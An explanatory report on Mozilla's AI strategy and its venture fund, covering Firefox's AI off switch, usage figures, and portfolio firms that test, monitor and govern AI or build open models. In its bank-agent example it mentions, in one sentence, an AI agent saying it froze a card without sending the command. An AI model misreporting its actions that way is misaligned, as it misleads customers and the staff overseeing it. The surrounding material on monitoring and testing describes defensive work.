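Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the Corporation's chief executive, promised an AI "kill switch" in December 2025, and it arrived in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* describes a single setting, "Block AI enhancements", that turns off all of Firefox's generative AI features, including future ones, and stops pop-ups that promote them. The setting stays in place when Firefox updates.

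Users can instead leave each feature available, enable it or block it. At launch the controls covered translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and the sidebar chatbots. Mozilla later added Smart Window. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) notes that the panel also shows which features run on the user's own computer and which send data elsewhere.

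Press reports disagree about whether Firefox blocks AI features by default. Heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* reports that it does, but Mozilla's own post tells people who want no AI to turn the block on themselves. Mozilla is more likely to be right about its own software, so people who do nothing will probably still see invitations to try AI features.

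The switch is in the desktop browser's settings. Firefox for iPhone has its own AI features, and Mozilla's post doesn't mention a similar switch for them.

### Thunderbird

Thunderbird relies less on Mozilla's money than Firefox does because it depends "in great part" on user donations and volunteer code. In 2025 its developers added support for Microsoft Exchange, the email system many large employers use, and overhauled the interface. They also rewrote significant parts of the program in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors.

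The main plan for 2026 was Thunderbird Pro, a service with secure email hosting. It would give Thunderbird income besides donations, and give users an alternative to Google or Microsoft email. AI is a smaller part of the plan. Mozilla said in January that the team would experiment with optional, privacy-first AI tools under the name Thunderbird Assist. Thunderbird's side of Mozilla also has an enterprise product, Thunderbolt.

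### How many people use them

Mozilla reported 145 million monthly Firefox users in its June 2025 strategy and about 200 million in its January 2026 report. The lower figure probably covers only desktop computers, which would leave about 55 million users on phones and tablets. The higher figure matches Mozilla's public usage data, which now combine desktop and mobile (Mozilla, 2026). That combined total has been roughly flat since 2021, so Firefox almost certainly didn't gain 55 million users in seven months.

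The public figures are for "clients", which are roughly copies of Firefox in use, rather than people. Somebody with Firefox on a laptop and a phone counts twice, and a family that shares one computer may count once. The number of people is probably lower than the 200 million Mozilla often cites.

Outside estimates look worse. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes figures from the analytics company Statcounter that show Firefox's share of the browser market falling from 5.88% in June 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026. Mozilla employees replied that Statcounter may miss Firefox users who block trackers. PiunikaWeb was only partly convinced, because people use blockers in other browsers too, and some of those browsers are holding steady or growing.

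Both sets of figures could be right. Statcounter measures visits to websites, so Firefox's share would fall if the same number of people used it less often. That would hurt Mozilla's finances even with 200 million clients, because royalties depend on how much people search.

Mozilla's figures for Thunderbird also conflict. One page of the January report lists about 20 million monthly users, and another lists over 20 million daily users. The monthly figure is safer to use, since many people who open an email program in a given month don't open it every day.

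### The dispute over AI in Firefox

Some Firefox users want Mozilla to spend its money on the browser rather than AI. A former Mozilla employee recalls on hidde.blog that there was "wide backlash" when Mozilla announced its plan for an AI browser. The former employee had already switched to an AI-free offshoot of Firefox and sighed at the news, but after reading more found most of the features fairly sensible.

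*The Mozilla Cycle, Part III*, daily.dev's summary of a critical essay, goes further and accuses Mozilla of making Firefox an AI-first browser against its community's wishes and of relying on models from large companies that publish the weights but not the training data. The complaint about the models is largely accurate. But the summary also describes AI Window, now called Smart Window, as mandatory, when it is optional.

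Mozilla replies that people's doubts about AI are "completely reasonable", that anyone can turn it off, and that about 80% of its budget goes to core products. The off switch helps people who don't want to see AI in their browser, but not those who object to paying for it, because the developers who build Smart Window cost the same whether or not a user blocks it. The 80% figure doesn't resolve that objection either, since it may include some AI features.

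Dropping AI would also be risky, because Mozilla expects chatbots to reduce its search income. According to the daily.dev summary, Mozilla aims to increase its non-search revenue by 20% a year. If it started from the $79 million that its smaller customers paid in 2024, it would reach about $164 million in 2028, a third of what Google appears to pay now. Firefox would therefore still depend on Google even if Mozilla's AI products met the target.

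## How Mozilla Ventures invests

Mozilla Ventures invests in young companies outside Mozilla, so it comes closest to what the headlines about the $1.4 billion described. But the fund is small. At the end of 2024, the Mozilla group's stakes in private companies had a total book value of $23.9 million, about 1.7% of the group's net assets.

### The size of the fund

Mozilla (2022) announced the fund in Lisbon on 2 November and promised "an initial $35 million" for internet companies that protect privacy, decentralise digital power and make AI more trustworthy. It named the first three companies the same day. Secure AI Labs protects patient data in medical research, Block Party made an app for people facing harassment on social media, and heylogin sells a password manager to businesses.

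In *Backing bold ideas*, Nanabhay counted more than 45 investments by late 2024, and Mozilla Ventures added 10 companies in 2025. That makes more than 55, although Mozilla said only "over 50" in its January report. In 2026 the fund has announced investments in at least three more companies, Adaption, Galtea and Era. Some of these deals may have closed before they were announced. In early 2026, the fund also explained why it had invested in Union.ai, which Mozilla had already counted among its 2025 investments. Mozilla said it would expand its investing in 2026 but set no target.

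Mozilla doesn't appear to have raised a second fund. In its strategy, Mozilla calls the current one "Fund I" and allows 10 to 12 years "per fund", so it probably expects to have more. It invited interested investors to get in touch in 2022, but it seems to be the fund's only investor, since it wants the returns to replenish its own reserves and the fund's three directors all have long or senior roles at Mozilla. According to Mozilla, the directors are Mark Surman, chief operating officer Amy Keating, and Bob Lisbonne, a former venture capitalist who launched the Mozilla project while at Netscape.

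Mozilla Ventures invests Mozilla's own money, so it can accept a lower return from a company that advances Mozilla's mission. Most venture funds manage other people's money and have to offer a competitive return. The drawback is that any new money for the fund would have to come from Mozilla's reserves, which Mozilla may need for Firefox.

### From first contact to investment

Era, which is building a software platform for AI gadgets, is one of the fund's newest investments. In April 2026, Mozilla Ventures reported that Era had raised $11 million to date, including a $9 million seed round. Abstract Ventures and BoxGroup led the round, and Mozilla Ventures and Collaborative Fund joined it.

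Mozilla Ventures finds companies in several ways. It has worked with Betaworks, a startup investor, on accelerators, which are short programmes that help new companies develop. It also finds founders through Mozilla's network. One is Remy Muhire, a former Mozilla fellow who founded the Rwandan voice technology company Pindo. The fund learned about Galtea, which tests AI agents, during a visit to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Founders can also write to the fund directly.

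Mozilla describes the fund as a "radar" for trends, talent and possible partners, so an investment can be useful to Mozilla even if it never makes much money. Flower, whose federated training is now part of Mozilla's AI strategy, is probably the best example.

Next, the fund checks that the company's product advances "one or more" of the Mozilla Manifesto's values, such as privacy, inclusion or transparency, and that the business has a good chance of commercial success. In its current strategy, Mozilla prioritises people's control over their own experience, decentralisation, open source, and a balance between commercial and public benefit.

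This test leaves a lot to judgement. A password manager can qualify on privacy alone, and companies don't have to publish their code. In June 2025, Mozilla counted "10+" companies working on open-source AI among the roughly 50 the fund had backed. So the fund supports a wider range of companies than one might expect from Mozilla's talk of open source beating the largest AI companies.

Mozilla Ventures mostly invests at the seed stage or in a Series A, the larger round that follows. It occasionally backs later-stage companies, or companies outside its usual themes, if they fit the mission closely. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, must be one of these exceptions, since it had outgrown the seed stage before the fund opened.

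The size of a typical cheque is uncertain. NFX's *Mozilla Ventures*, an investor directory entry, gives a range of $100,000 to $5 million and a usual amount of $1.5 million. The usual amount looks too high, because 55 cheques of that size would total more than $82 million, over twice the fund's announced $35 million. Dividing $35 million among 55 companies gives about $640,000 each and leaves nothing for later investments in the same companies. Unless Mozilla has added money since 2022, the average first cheque must be smaller than this.

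Ten new investments a year at $640,000 each would cost $6.4 million, about 5% of the $130 million Mozilla budgeted for expanding into AI in 2026. Even twice as many investments would use only about 10% of that budget.

Because its cheques are small, Mozilla Ventures often joins rounds that other investors lead. The lead investor usually supplies the largest share of the money and negotiates the price and main terms, which smaller investors can accept or refuse. Joining these rounds lets Mozilla spread its money over many companies and rely partly on the lead investors' research, but leaves it little influence over the terms.

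Mozilla does have one tool of its own, the side letter, which is a separate agreement between a startup and one investor. It can add promises that the other investors don't receive. Mozilla calls its letters "a lightweight tool for aligning with founders" but hasn't explained what they require. A letter might, for instance, commit a company to reporting on how its product advances the Manifesto.

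After that, the fund mostly waits, because young companies rarely pay dividends. Investors usually get money back only when another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. On Mozilla's timetable of 10 to 12 years, the first fund would finish between 2032 and 2034.

### What a small shareholder can and can't do

Suppose Era's seed investors bought a fifth of the company for their $9 million, which is a fairly typical share. Era would be worth $45 million, and an investment of $600,000 would buy 1.3% of it. If Era later sold another fifth of the company in each of three rounds and Mozilla bought no more shares, Mozilla's stake would shrink to about 0.7%. Era would have to sell for about $5 billion for that stake to return the fund's original $35 million.

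Such a stake still carries some rights. Startup investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company sells for a low price, these shares entitle them to recover their money before founders and employees receive anything. Investors can also vote on some major decisions. They may receive regular financial reports and have the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage of the company, though startups often reserve these two rights for larger investors.

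Mozilla Ventures has kept investing in at least one company as that company grew. In early 2026 Fiddler AI, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, raised $30 million in a Series C, a later and larger kind of funding round. According to Mozilla Ventures, RPS Ventures led the round and Mozilla Ventures took part as an existing investor.

An investor with 1% of a company normally has no seat on the board and can't dismiss the chief executive, force the company to pay dividends or stop it from changing its product. It often can't sell its shares freely. Most importantly for Mozilla, it usually can't prevent a takeover. If OpenAI offered to buy a company in the portfolio, the founders and main investors could accept, and a common clause in shareholder agreements would force Mozilla to sell too. Mozilla would make money, but a company it wants to challenge would get the technology.

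A side letter could give Mozilla a veto over such a sale, but lead investors would probably not let a 1% shareholder block their main route to a profit. Mozilla's word "lightweight" also suggests something much weaker. The fund therefore has most of its influence before it invests, when it can still choose a different company.

### What the stakes are worth

Mozilla's accounts list the $23.9 million as non-marketable investments. This heading normally covers shares in unlisted companies, and sometimes loans or other agreements that convert into shares. The accounts cover the whole Mozilla group, so the figure may include stakes that other Mozilla organisations bought directly.

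Under US accounting rules, an investor can usually record a stake in a private company at the price it paid. The investor lowers the value if the company is clearly in trouble, and raises it only when somebody pays a higher price for the same or similar shares. If Mozilla uses this common method, a stake that cost $600,000 would stay at $600,000 even if the company's sales grew tenfold, as long as nobody bought new shares. A later funding round at a higher price might not change the figure either, because new shares often come with better rights and may not count as similar.

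The method can also overvalue a stake. A stake in a struggling startup may stay on the books at its original cost for a year or two, until the startup tries to raise money and fails. But the method can undervalue a stake by much more, because an investor can lose no more than it paid, while a successful stake can grow to many times its cost.

The fund would become a large part of Mozilla's wealth only if it were remarkably successful. Even at three times their book value, its stakes would be worth about $72 million, roughly 5% of the group's net assets.

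### The companies in the portfolio

Nanabhay divides the fund's interests into trustworthy AI, healthy communities, and security and privacy. The table sorts 30 of the fund's companies, a little over half, into narrower categories based on what they do. "By 2024" means that Mozilla invested in 2024 or earlier. The dates for Webacy and Mammoth come from PipeSeed, an investor database.

| Type | Company | Country | Year of investment |
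|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and testing | Credo AI (governance software) | US | By 2024 |
| | Fiddler AI (monitoring) | US | By 2024 |
| | Holistic AI (governance software) | UK | By 2024 |
| | Armilla AI (insurance for AI) | Canada | By 2024 |
| | Trail (governance software) | Germany | By 2024 |
| | Themis AI (model reliability) | US | By 2024 |
| | Galtea (tests for AI agents) | Spain | 2026 |
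| Open models and infrastructure | Hugging Face (model sharing) | US | By 2025 |
| | Flower (federated training) | Germany | By 2024 |
| | Nous Research (open models) | US | By 2024 |
| | Answer.AI (research lab) | US | By 2024 |
| | Lelapa AI (African language models) | South Africa | By 2024 |
| | Probabl (machine-learning tools) | France | By 2024 |
| | Oumi (open-source AI) | US | 2025 |
| | Jozu (AI packaging and deployment) | Canada | 2025 |
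| | Union.ai (AI workflows) | US | 2025 |
| | Adaption (adaptable models) | US | 2026 |
| Privacy and security | Secure AI Labs (patient data) | US | 2022 |
| | heylogin (passwords) | Germany | 2022 |
| | Webacy (safety for crypto wallets) | US | 2023 |
| | Truepic (image authenticity) | US | By 2024 |
| | Germ Network (private messaging) | US | 2024 |
| | Javelin (AI security) | US | By 2025 |
| | Roseman (encrypted data analysis) | Netherlands | 2025 |
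| Social and consumer | Block Party (online safety) | US | 2022 |
| | Mammoth (social media app) | US | 2023 |
| | Pindo (voice and messaging services) | Rwanda | By 2024 |
| | Musubi (content moderation) | US | 2025 |
| | Koodos (personal data) | US | 2025 |
| | Era (software for AI gadgets) | Probably US | 2026 |

Some companies could fit in more than one group. Musubi and Pindo, for instance, sell to businesses, although consumers see the results.

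The fund invests worldwide, but 19 of these 30 companies are American. ONE's *Mozilla Ventures*, a page in a Spanish government database of startups, has an incomplete list from September 2024 on which 19 of 31 companies are in the US. Enterprise software was the largest industry on that list, so many of the companies need to sell to corporate technology departments.

The companies also get some help besides money. Filament, a startup in the portfolio, worked with the Mozilla Builders programme to extend a programming toolkit so that phone app developers could more easily reuse code written in Rust. More than 30 portfolio companies were due to attend the 2025 Mozilla Festival in Barcelona, with 15 sessions and 17 booths, according to Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Ventures Startups*. Mozilla's name and contacts may be more useful to a company with a dozen employees than a slightly larger investment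 from an unknown firm.

### Results so far

Mozilla doesn't seem to have published a rate of return for the fund or announced a profitable sale of any stake. It also doesn't appear to have announced that any portfolio companies have closed, but with more than 55 young companies in the portfolio, a few have probably failed. Mozilla's January figure of "50+ equity holdings" is too rough to show how many.

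Some companies have made progress. Fiddler attracted new investors, and in August 2026 the fund reported that Pindo had helped I&M Bank launch Rwanda's first AI banking agent that speaks Kinyarwanda. Block Party changed direction. By November 2024, according to Mozilla Ventures, it had a tool that fixes 223 privacy settings across people's online accounts, and the Washington Post had recommended it. These companies can raise money and release products, but this is little evidence that Mozilla will make a profit, since both often happen years before any profit.

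Even excellent returns would replace little of Google's payments. If the fund turned $35 million into $105 million over 11 years, Mozilla would gain $70 million, or about $6.4 million a year. That is little more than 1% of what Google appears to pay a year. The fund makes more sense as a cheap way to help other companies and learn from them than as a new source of income.

### What founders told Mozilla

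In November 2025 Mozilla brought together 50 founders from 30 portfolio companies for three days at the festival in Barcelona. Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment* summarises the resulting report, a collection of 16 essays. Because Mozilla chose these founders and has a stake in their success, the report is more reliable as evidence of their beliefs than of what works.

Many of the founders Mozilla Ventures backs see openness as a business strategy. They accept that training the most advanced models costs enormous sums and that a few laboratories dominate the field. But they think a smaller company can compete if outside developers trust its software, find its faults and build on it. Union.ai's workflow software, Flyte, has become a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, which can reassure customers that no single company will take it away.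 Building a community of developers takes time, and one founder spoke of "years of nurturing" before one forms.

Lelapa AI has a different idea of openness, treating African language data as cultural property. Its licence, inspired by Māori ideas about control of data, is meant to ensure that a language's speakers benefit when others use the data. To get a fairer share of the data's value, Lelapa accepts tighter control over it, which may put off some developers.

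The founders' most useful observation was that big companies buy from the largest cloud providers because nobody loses their job for choosing a famous supplier. To compete, open products need dull but essential features such as a single company login, limits on what each employee can access, and records of who did what. Convenience is therefore only part of the problem, because a developer may find an open tool easy to use but be unable to persuade the manager who would be blamed if it failed.

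The founders also advised others to choose investors who share their aims, because the wrong ones can gradually weaken a company's mission. Mozilla can be an investor who shares those aims, but it usually supplies only a small part of the money. In a round like Era's, the founders would need the lead investors to share them too.

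## Portfolio companies that test, monitor and govern AI

Several of the fund's companies sell to the cautious managers the founders described in Barcelona, who would take the blame if an AI system failed. The companies' products help a business decide whether to use an AI system, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. Most of these products work with closed models as well as open ones, so they could either weaken the largest AI companies or help them sell.

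Businesses need special tools to monitor AI because ordinary monitoring software mainly checks that servers respond and requests finish. Imoh (2026), in *What Is AI Observability?*, points out that an AI feature can give a wrong answer even though every service behind it reports success. For example, ordinary monitoring would show no fault in a chatbot that quotes the wrong mortgage fee.

### Credo AI and Trail

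Credo AI, founded in 2020, makes governance software, which helps a company keep track of its AI systems and the rules that apply to them. A large company may have hundreds of such systems, bought by departments that rarely talk to one another. With Credo AI's software, it works through roughly these steps:

1. It lists each use of AI in a registry, with the model and the supplier.
2. It searches for "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval.
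3. It scores the risk of each use and checks it against laws such as the EU AI Act.
4. It gathers evidence, such as test results, and sends it to the managers who must approve the system.
5. It updates the records when the system changes, so that they are ready for an audit.

The software's usefulness depends on the evidence people put into it. It can show that nobody has tested a chatbot for bias, but someone still has to run the test.

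Credo AI's customers in 2024 included Mastercard, the defence company Northrop Grumman and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, according to Startbase's *Credo AI secures 21 million US dollars* (2024). Booz Allen has also invested in Credo AI, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than Mastercard's.

Credo AI raised $21 million in July 2024, bringing its total to $41.3 million. Mozilla Ventures led the round with CrimsoNox Capital and FPV Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Credo AI raises $21M to help enterprises deploy AI safely and responsibly*. This was unusual for the fund, which mostly writes small cheques in rounds led by others. Credo AI still appears to be independent, and the research firm Forrester named it a leader in its field in 2025. It has since added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to the rules its customers can check their AI against.

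Trail, a Munich startup, sells a similar product on a much smaller scale. It raised €1.45 million in July 2024, as EU-Startups reported in *Munich-based trail secures €1.45 million pre-seed for its AI governance copilot* (2024). NP-Hard Ventures led the round, and Mozilla Ventures took part.

### Galtea

Galtea tests AI agents before release. Its founders, Jorge Palomar and Baybars Kulebi, worked at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where they saw that developers lacked affordable test data. They spun the company out of the centre in October 2024, according to The Next Web (2026).

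Galtea generates artificial test cases based on what an AI agent is supposed to do, including rare situations and attempts to make the agent misbehave. It runs the agent through them and scores the results with measures chosen for the task. Developers then fix any faults the tests reveal and run them again. Mozilla Ventures' *Building the Evaluation Layer for AI Agents* says the tests cover quality, security and realistic use.

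An agent that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In 100,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to about 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations, which is hard to achieve with artificial data because real customers ask things nobody anticipated.

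Galtea's early customers include the telecoms company Telefónica and ABANCA, a Spanish bank. In March 2026 Galtea raised $3.2 million in a seed round led by 42CAP, a German fund, bringing its total funding to $4.1 million, according to Tech.eu's *Galtea lands $3.2M to cut costly AI testing delays* (2026). It has introduced a self-service version, which could bring in smaller customers. But the company is very young and has raised about a tenth as much as Credo AI.

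### Fiddler AI

Fiddler, founded in 2018, is the most mature of these four companies. Developers can use it to compare models and settings before launch, but its main business is observability, which means recording what an AI system does in enough detail to explain its failures. Fiddler AI's *Overview* describes the process:

1. Developers connect their agent to Fiddler, which records its requests to AI models and its use of other software. Staff can view these records for a whole application, one conversation, one agent or a single step.
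2. Fiddler's own small models, called Centor, score the text for problems such as harmful content, personal data and made-up answers.
3. Fiddler looks for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or the results it produces.
4. If a measure crosses a limit set by the customer, Fiddler sends an alert, and staff can trace the problem back to the step where it began.

Fiddler also sells guardrails, which use the same scores to block harmful prompts and answers as they occur. The company says the check takes less than 80 milliseconds (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Each safety score runs from 0 to 1, and by default Fiddler treats 0.5 or above as unsafe. Customers can change this limit. A lower one catches more bad answers but also blocks more good ones.

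One of Fiddler's measures of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category at two times:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort customers' questions. At launch, 50% are about cards, 30% about payments and 20% about loans. Six months later, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Cards add about 0.10 to the index, payments add nothing and loans add 0.14, for a total of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a small change and anything above 0.25 is a large one, so the bank should probably investigate. It may find nothing wrong, because an advertising campaign for loans could cause the same shift.

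Fiddler's customers include the audience-measurement company Nielsen. When Fiddler announced its Series C in January 2026, it said its revenue had more than quadrupled in 18 months. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Deliver the First Control Plane* (2026) puts the company's total funding at $100 million but doesn't give its revenue in dollars, so the growth may have started from a low base.

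In early November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler and turn its software into a product called Falcon Observe. The price was $400 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase by the end of its current financial quarter in January 2027.

Fiddler's sale to CrowdStrike would be the fund's first publicly known sale this large. Mozilla hasn't disclosed its stake, but 1% of $400 million would be $4 million, about a ninth of the $35 million it first committed to the fund. Mozilla could receive less, because CrowdStrike will pay part of the price in shares, handed over gradually as conditions are met, and some of those may go to Fiddler's staff.

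### Holistic AI, Armilla AI, Themis AI, Vera and Truepic

**Holistic AI**, a competitor of Credo AI, sells governance software to large companies, smaller businesses and governments. Mozilla Ventures announced its investment in the company in March 2024.

**Armilla AI**, a Toronto company, insures against losses from AI failures. An insurer has good reason to examine a system carefully because it can lose money by misjudging the risk.

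**Themis AI** came out of work by MIT alumni and professors. Its technology checks training data for gaps and biases that could make a model unreliable, especially in rare or high-risk situations.

**Vera** is one of the companies that Nanabhay credits with building technical infrastructure for training, deploying and managing AI. He gives no details of its product.

**Truepic** helps people check where a photo or video came from and whether someone has altered it. It would be of little use for checking a chatbot's answers.

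### A bank's customer-service agent

Suppose an Irish bank wants an agent to answer questions about its accounts and freeze lost cards. It builds the agent on Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and gives it the bank's price list. The bank could use the companies' products at four points:

| Stage | Product | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Credo AI or Trail | Missing tests, approvals or records | Wrong answers in actual conversations |
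| Testing | Galtea | Mistakes in simulated conversations | Situations the tests leave out |
| Daily use | Fiddler | Unsafe text, personal data, drift, answers that conflict with the price list | Mistakes in the price list itself |
| After a failure | Armilla AI | Nothing at this point, but it may pay for the loss | Losses the policy excludes |

Suppose the agent tells a customer that she can repay her mortgage early for free, when the bank charges a fee. Galtea would catch this before release if one of its tests covered early repayment and the bank had supplied the correct answer. Fiddler could catch it during the conversation, because its check for made-up answers compares the reply with documents the bank provides. But if the bank's price list was out of date and didn't mention the fee, the wrong answer would match it and pass the check.

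The bank can also use the records to detect when the agent says it has frozen a card but never sent the command.

Credo AI's software would help the bank find out afterwards who had approved the agent, what tests they had relied on and which other systems used the same price list, but it wouldn't detect either mistake as it happened.

The bank has a strong reason to pay for these checks, since it would probably have to compensate the customer itself. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Damages were only 812 Canadian dollars, according to Paul (2026) in *The AI Governance Handbook*, but a bank that gave thousands of customers the same wrong answer could lose far more.

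Fiddler AI says its guardrails support only English, so a Spanish bank such as ABANCA would need another product to block bad answers in Spanish.

These tools let the bank see what it sends to Claude and what comes back, but not the model's weights or training data. When Anthropic retires a version of Claude, the bank must switch to another and rerun its tests. Monitoring tools sometimes see even less. Fiddler AI's *Agentic AI Overview* warns that the activity records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leave out the text of the model's responses. Fiddler offers a plug-in that captures this text, but in general an outside monitor depends partly on what the model's owner makes available.

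### How the EU AI Act affects demand

The EU AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as deciding whether a person qualifies for a loan. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and provide human oversight, and governance software can help with all three. The duties are lighter for the Irish bank's agent as long as it only answers questions and freezes cards, and the main one is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

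Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament backed a delay.

The later dates probably hurt governance companies most, because a customer can put off buying software for a rule that doesn't apply yet. Credo AI named the Act among the new rules behind its growth in 2024. Its large American customers give it some protection, since they must also satisfy other laws and their own boards. Trail is likely to be more exposed because it has raised only €1.45 million, and sixteen months is a long time to wait for customers. Some buyers will still start early, because building a full list of their AI systems takes time.

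Galtea and Fiddler have less to lose from the delay. A wrong answer about a mortgage costs a bank money whether or not the Act applies, and Fiddler's reported growth came before any of the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

### Whether they check the power of OpenAI and Anthropic

These companies could make it easier to leave a closed model. A bank that has built a set of tests with Galtea can run them on a rival model to compare the results. Fiddler's software also shows what each model costs to run, so the bank can see whether a cheaper one does the job well enough. Without such evidence, a manager has to rely on a supplier's reputation, which favours the best-known suppliers. Lesser-known open models may therefore gain more from independent testing than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do.

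But the same evidence makes closed models safer to buy. A bank that was afraid to put Claude in front of customers may go ahead once it can test the agent, block its worst answers and insure against the rest. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, makes a similar argument for his company's AI off switch in a post quoted by Otto, saying that businesses will use more agents if they are confident they can shut them down.

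Lenders and other credit organisations with good AI governance were nearly three times as likely to report a high impact from AI as those with minimal governance, according to a study covered in The Datatech Times' *GICP study links AI governance to credit sector outcomes* (2026). This is only a correlation, and organisations that already use a lot of AI have more reason to govern it. Still, the study gives no sign that governance makes companies use less AI.

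The companies' partnerships also suggest that they see large technology companies more as allies than as opponents. Credo AI connected its software to Microsoft's AI platform in May 2025 and held its *AI Trust Summit* in partnership with Microsoft in October 2026. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models. Fiddler has worked with the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. It also supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but this isn't evidence of a business partnership, because a monitoring company that didn't support the most popular models would have few customers.

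Large companies are also moving into the business. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) covers 46 groups of suppliers and products, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as Credo AI, Holistic AI and Fiddler. Cloud providers can include monitoring with the models they sell, as they already do with safety filters and billing. A bank that relied on its cloud provider's tools would get both its model and its evidence about the model from the same company.

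Independent companies avoid that conflict, but larger companies keep buying them. Snowflake bought TruEra, Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. All three acquired companies worked on testing or protecting AI systems. Fiddler promised in January to be a "neutral" control system for AI, but CrowdStrike has its own AI models, called SafeMind, according to Alspach (2026) in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. The conflict is small for now because SafeMind is for cyber defence, so a bank choosing a model for customer service could still get a fair comparison from Fiddler.

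OpenAI and Anthropic probably gain more from this group than they lose. The tools can expose a bad model and help a customer replace it, which puts some pressure on both companies to improve quality and lower prices. But a bank can switch only if another model passes its tests, and the tools can't make either company release its weights, share its computing power or keep its terms the same.

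## Portfolio companies that build open models and the tools to run them

Mozilla Ventures has backed companies that help businesses find, adapt and run their own AI models. These companies are the closest thing in its portfolio to a direct alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. Only some of them train language models from scratch, and those models are small or well behind the leading ones. The strongest models in the group start from weights that other developers have released.

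| Company | Main product | Where its models come from | A major funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Site for sharing models | Mostly other developers; trains some small ones from scratch | $235 million, led by Salesforce (2023) |
| Flower | Software for federated training | Research models from scratch; its strongest model builds on others | $20 million, led by Felicis (2024) |
| Nous Research | Open models and agents | Some from scratch, some built on others | $50 million, led by Paradigm (2025) |
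| Lelapa AI | Models for African languages | From scratch | $2.5 million (2023) |
| Oumi | Open-source training software | Builds on others | $10 million (2025) |
| Adaption | Automated fine-tuning | Builds on others | $50 million, led by Emergence Capital (2026) |
| Union.ai | Software for running AI workflows | Makes no models | $19.1 million, led by NEA and Nava Ventures (2023) |
| Jozu | Software for packaging models | Makes no models | Unclear |

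Mozilla doesn't appear to have said how much it put into any of these companies.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, founded in 2016, runs the site where most developers look for open models. A developer uploads a model's weights with a page that describes what the model can do and how people may use it. Anyone can then download the weights, often with a line or two of code, or try the model in a web browser. The site also hosts datasets and small demonstration programs. Hugging Face earns money by selling subscriptions to businesses and renting out computing power.

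The site passed two million public models in 2025, about a year after it reached one million. Far fewer are distinct, because people also upload adapted and compressed copies. For instance, the site hosts Flower's Lizzy 7B at full size and in compressed versions for ordinary computers, according to Flower Labs' *Lizzy 7B*.

Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, IBM and Qualcomm all own part of Hugging Face. They invested in its 2023 round, which valued the company at $4.5 billion. Mozilla's stake must be tiny by comparison, because the full $23.9 million book value of its private stakes would have bought only about 0.5% of the company at that price.

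Hugging Face is still Mozilla's main example of an open-source AI company in its portfolio. Its big investors probably don't control it, since they compete with one another and none is known to hold a majority. Hugging Face also has less power over its users than the owner of a closed model does, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using their copy if the site closes or changes its terms. But the site's usefulness depends on the models people upload. Hugging Face's own models are small. SmolLM3, released in 2025 with its training recipe, has 3 billion parameters and can run on a laptop.

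### Flower and what Mozilla wants from it

Flower makes software for training AI on data without moving the data. Daniel Beutel, Taner Topal and Nicholas Lane met at the University of Cambridge and started Flower as a research project in 2020. They founded the company in 2023 and raised €3.6 million that year, according to Startup City Hamburg. Flower Labs (2024) announced a $20 million Series A led by the venture firm Felicis, and listed Mozilla Ventures and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, among its investors. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the round valued Flower at $100 million. If Mozilla had invested $640,000 at that price, it would own about 0.6%.

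These two rounds total about $24 million. Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) puts the total at more than £23 million, so either Flower has raised more since or the article should say dollars instead of pounds. The article also lists Britain's National Health Service and JP Morgan as clients. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, calls Flower "perhaps the largest" open-source project of its kind.

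Mozilla hopes both to profit from Flower and to weaken the big companies' advantage in computing power through federated training. It also wants to explore federated inference, in which several machines share the work of running a finished model. It planned other experiments with Flower in 2025 to let independent developers use data from people who consent.

### How federated learning works

Hospitals were an early use for federated learning because they often can't share patient records. Suppose two hospitals want to train a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. With Flower's software, they could do it like this:

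1. A central server creates a model and sends a copy to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while, which changes the model's weights.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the two sets of weights, giving more say to the hospital with more records.
5. The server sends the averaged model back, and the hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

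For each weight in the model, the server calculates:

new weight = (n₁ ÷ n) × w₁ + (n₂ ÷ n) × w₂ + … + (n_K ÷ n) × w_K

Here K is the number of sites, w₁ is the value of the weight after training at the first site, n₁ is the number of records there, and n is the total number of records at all sites.

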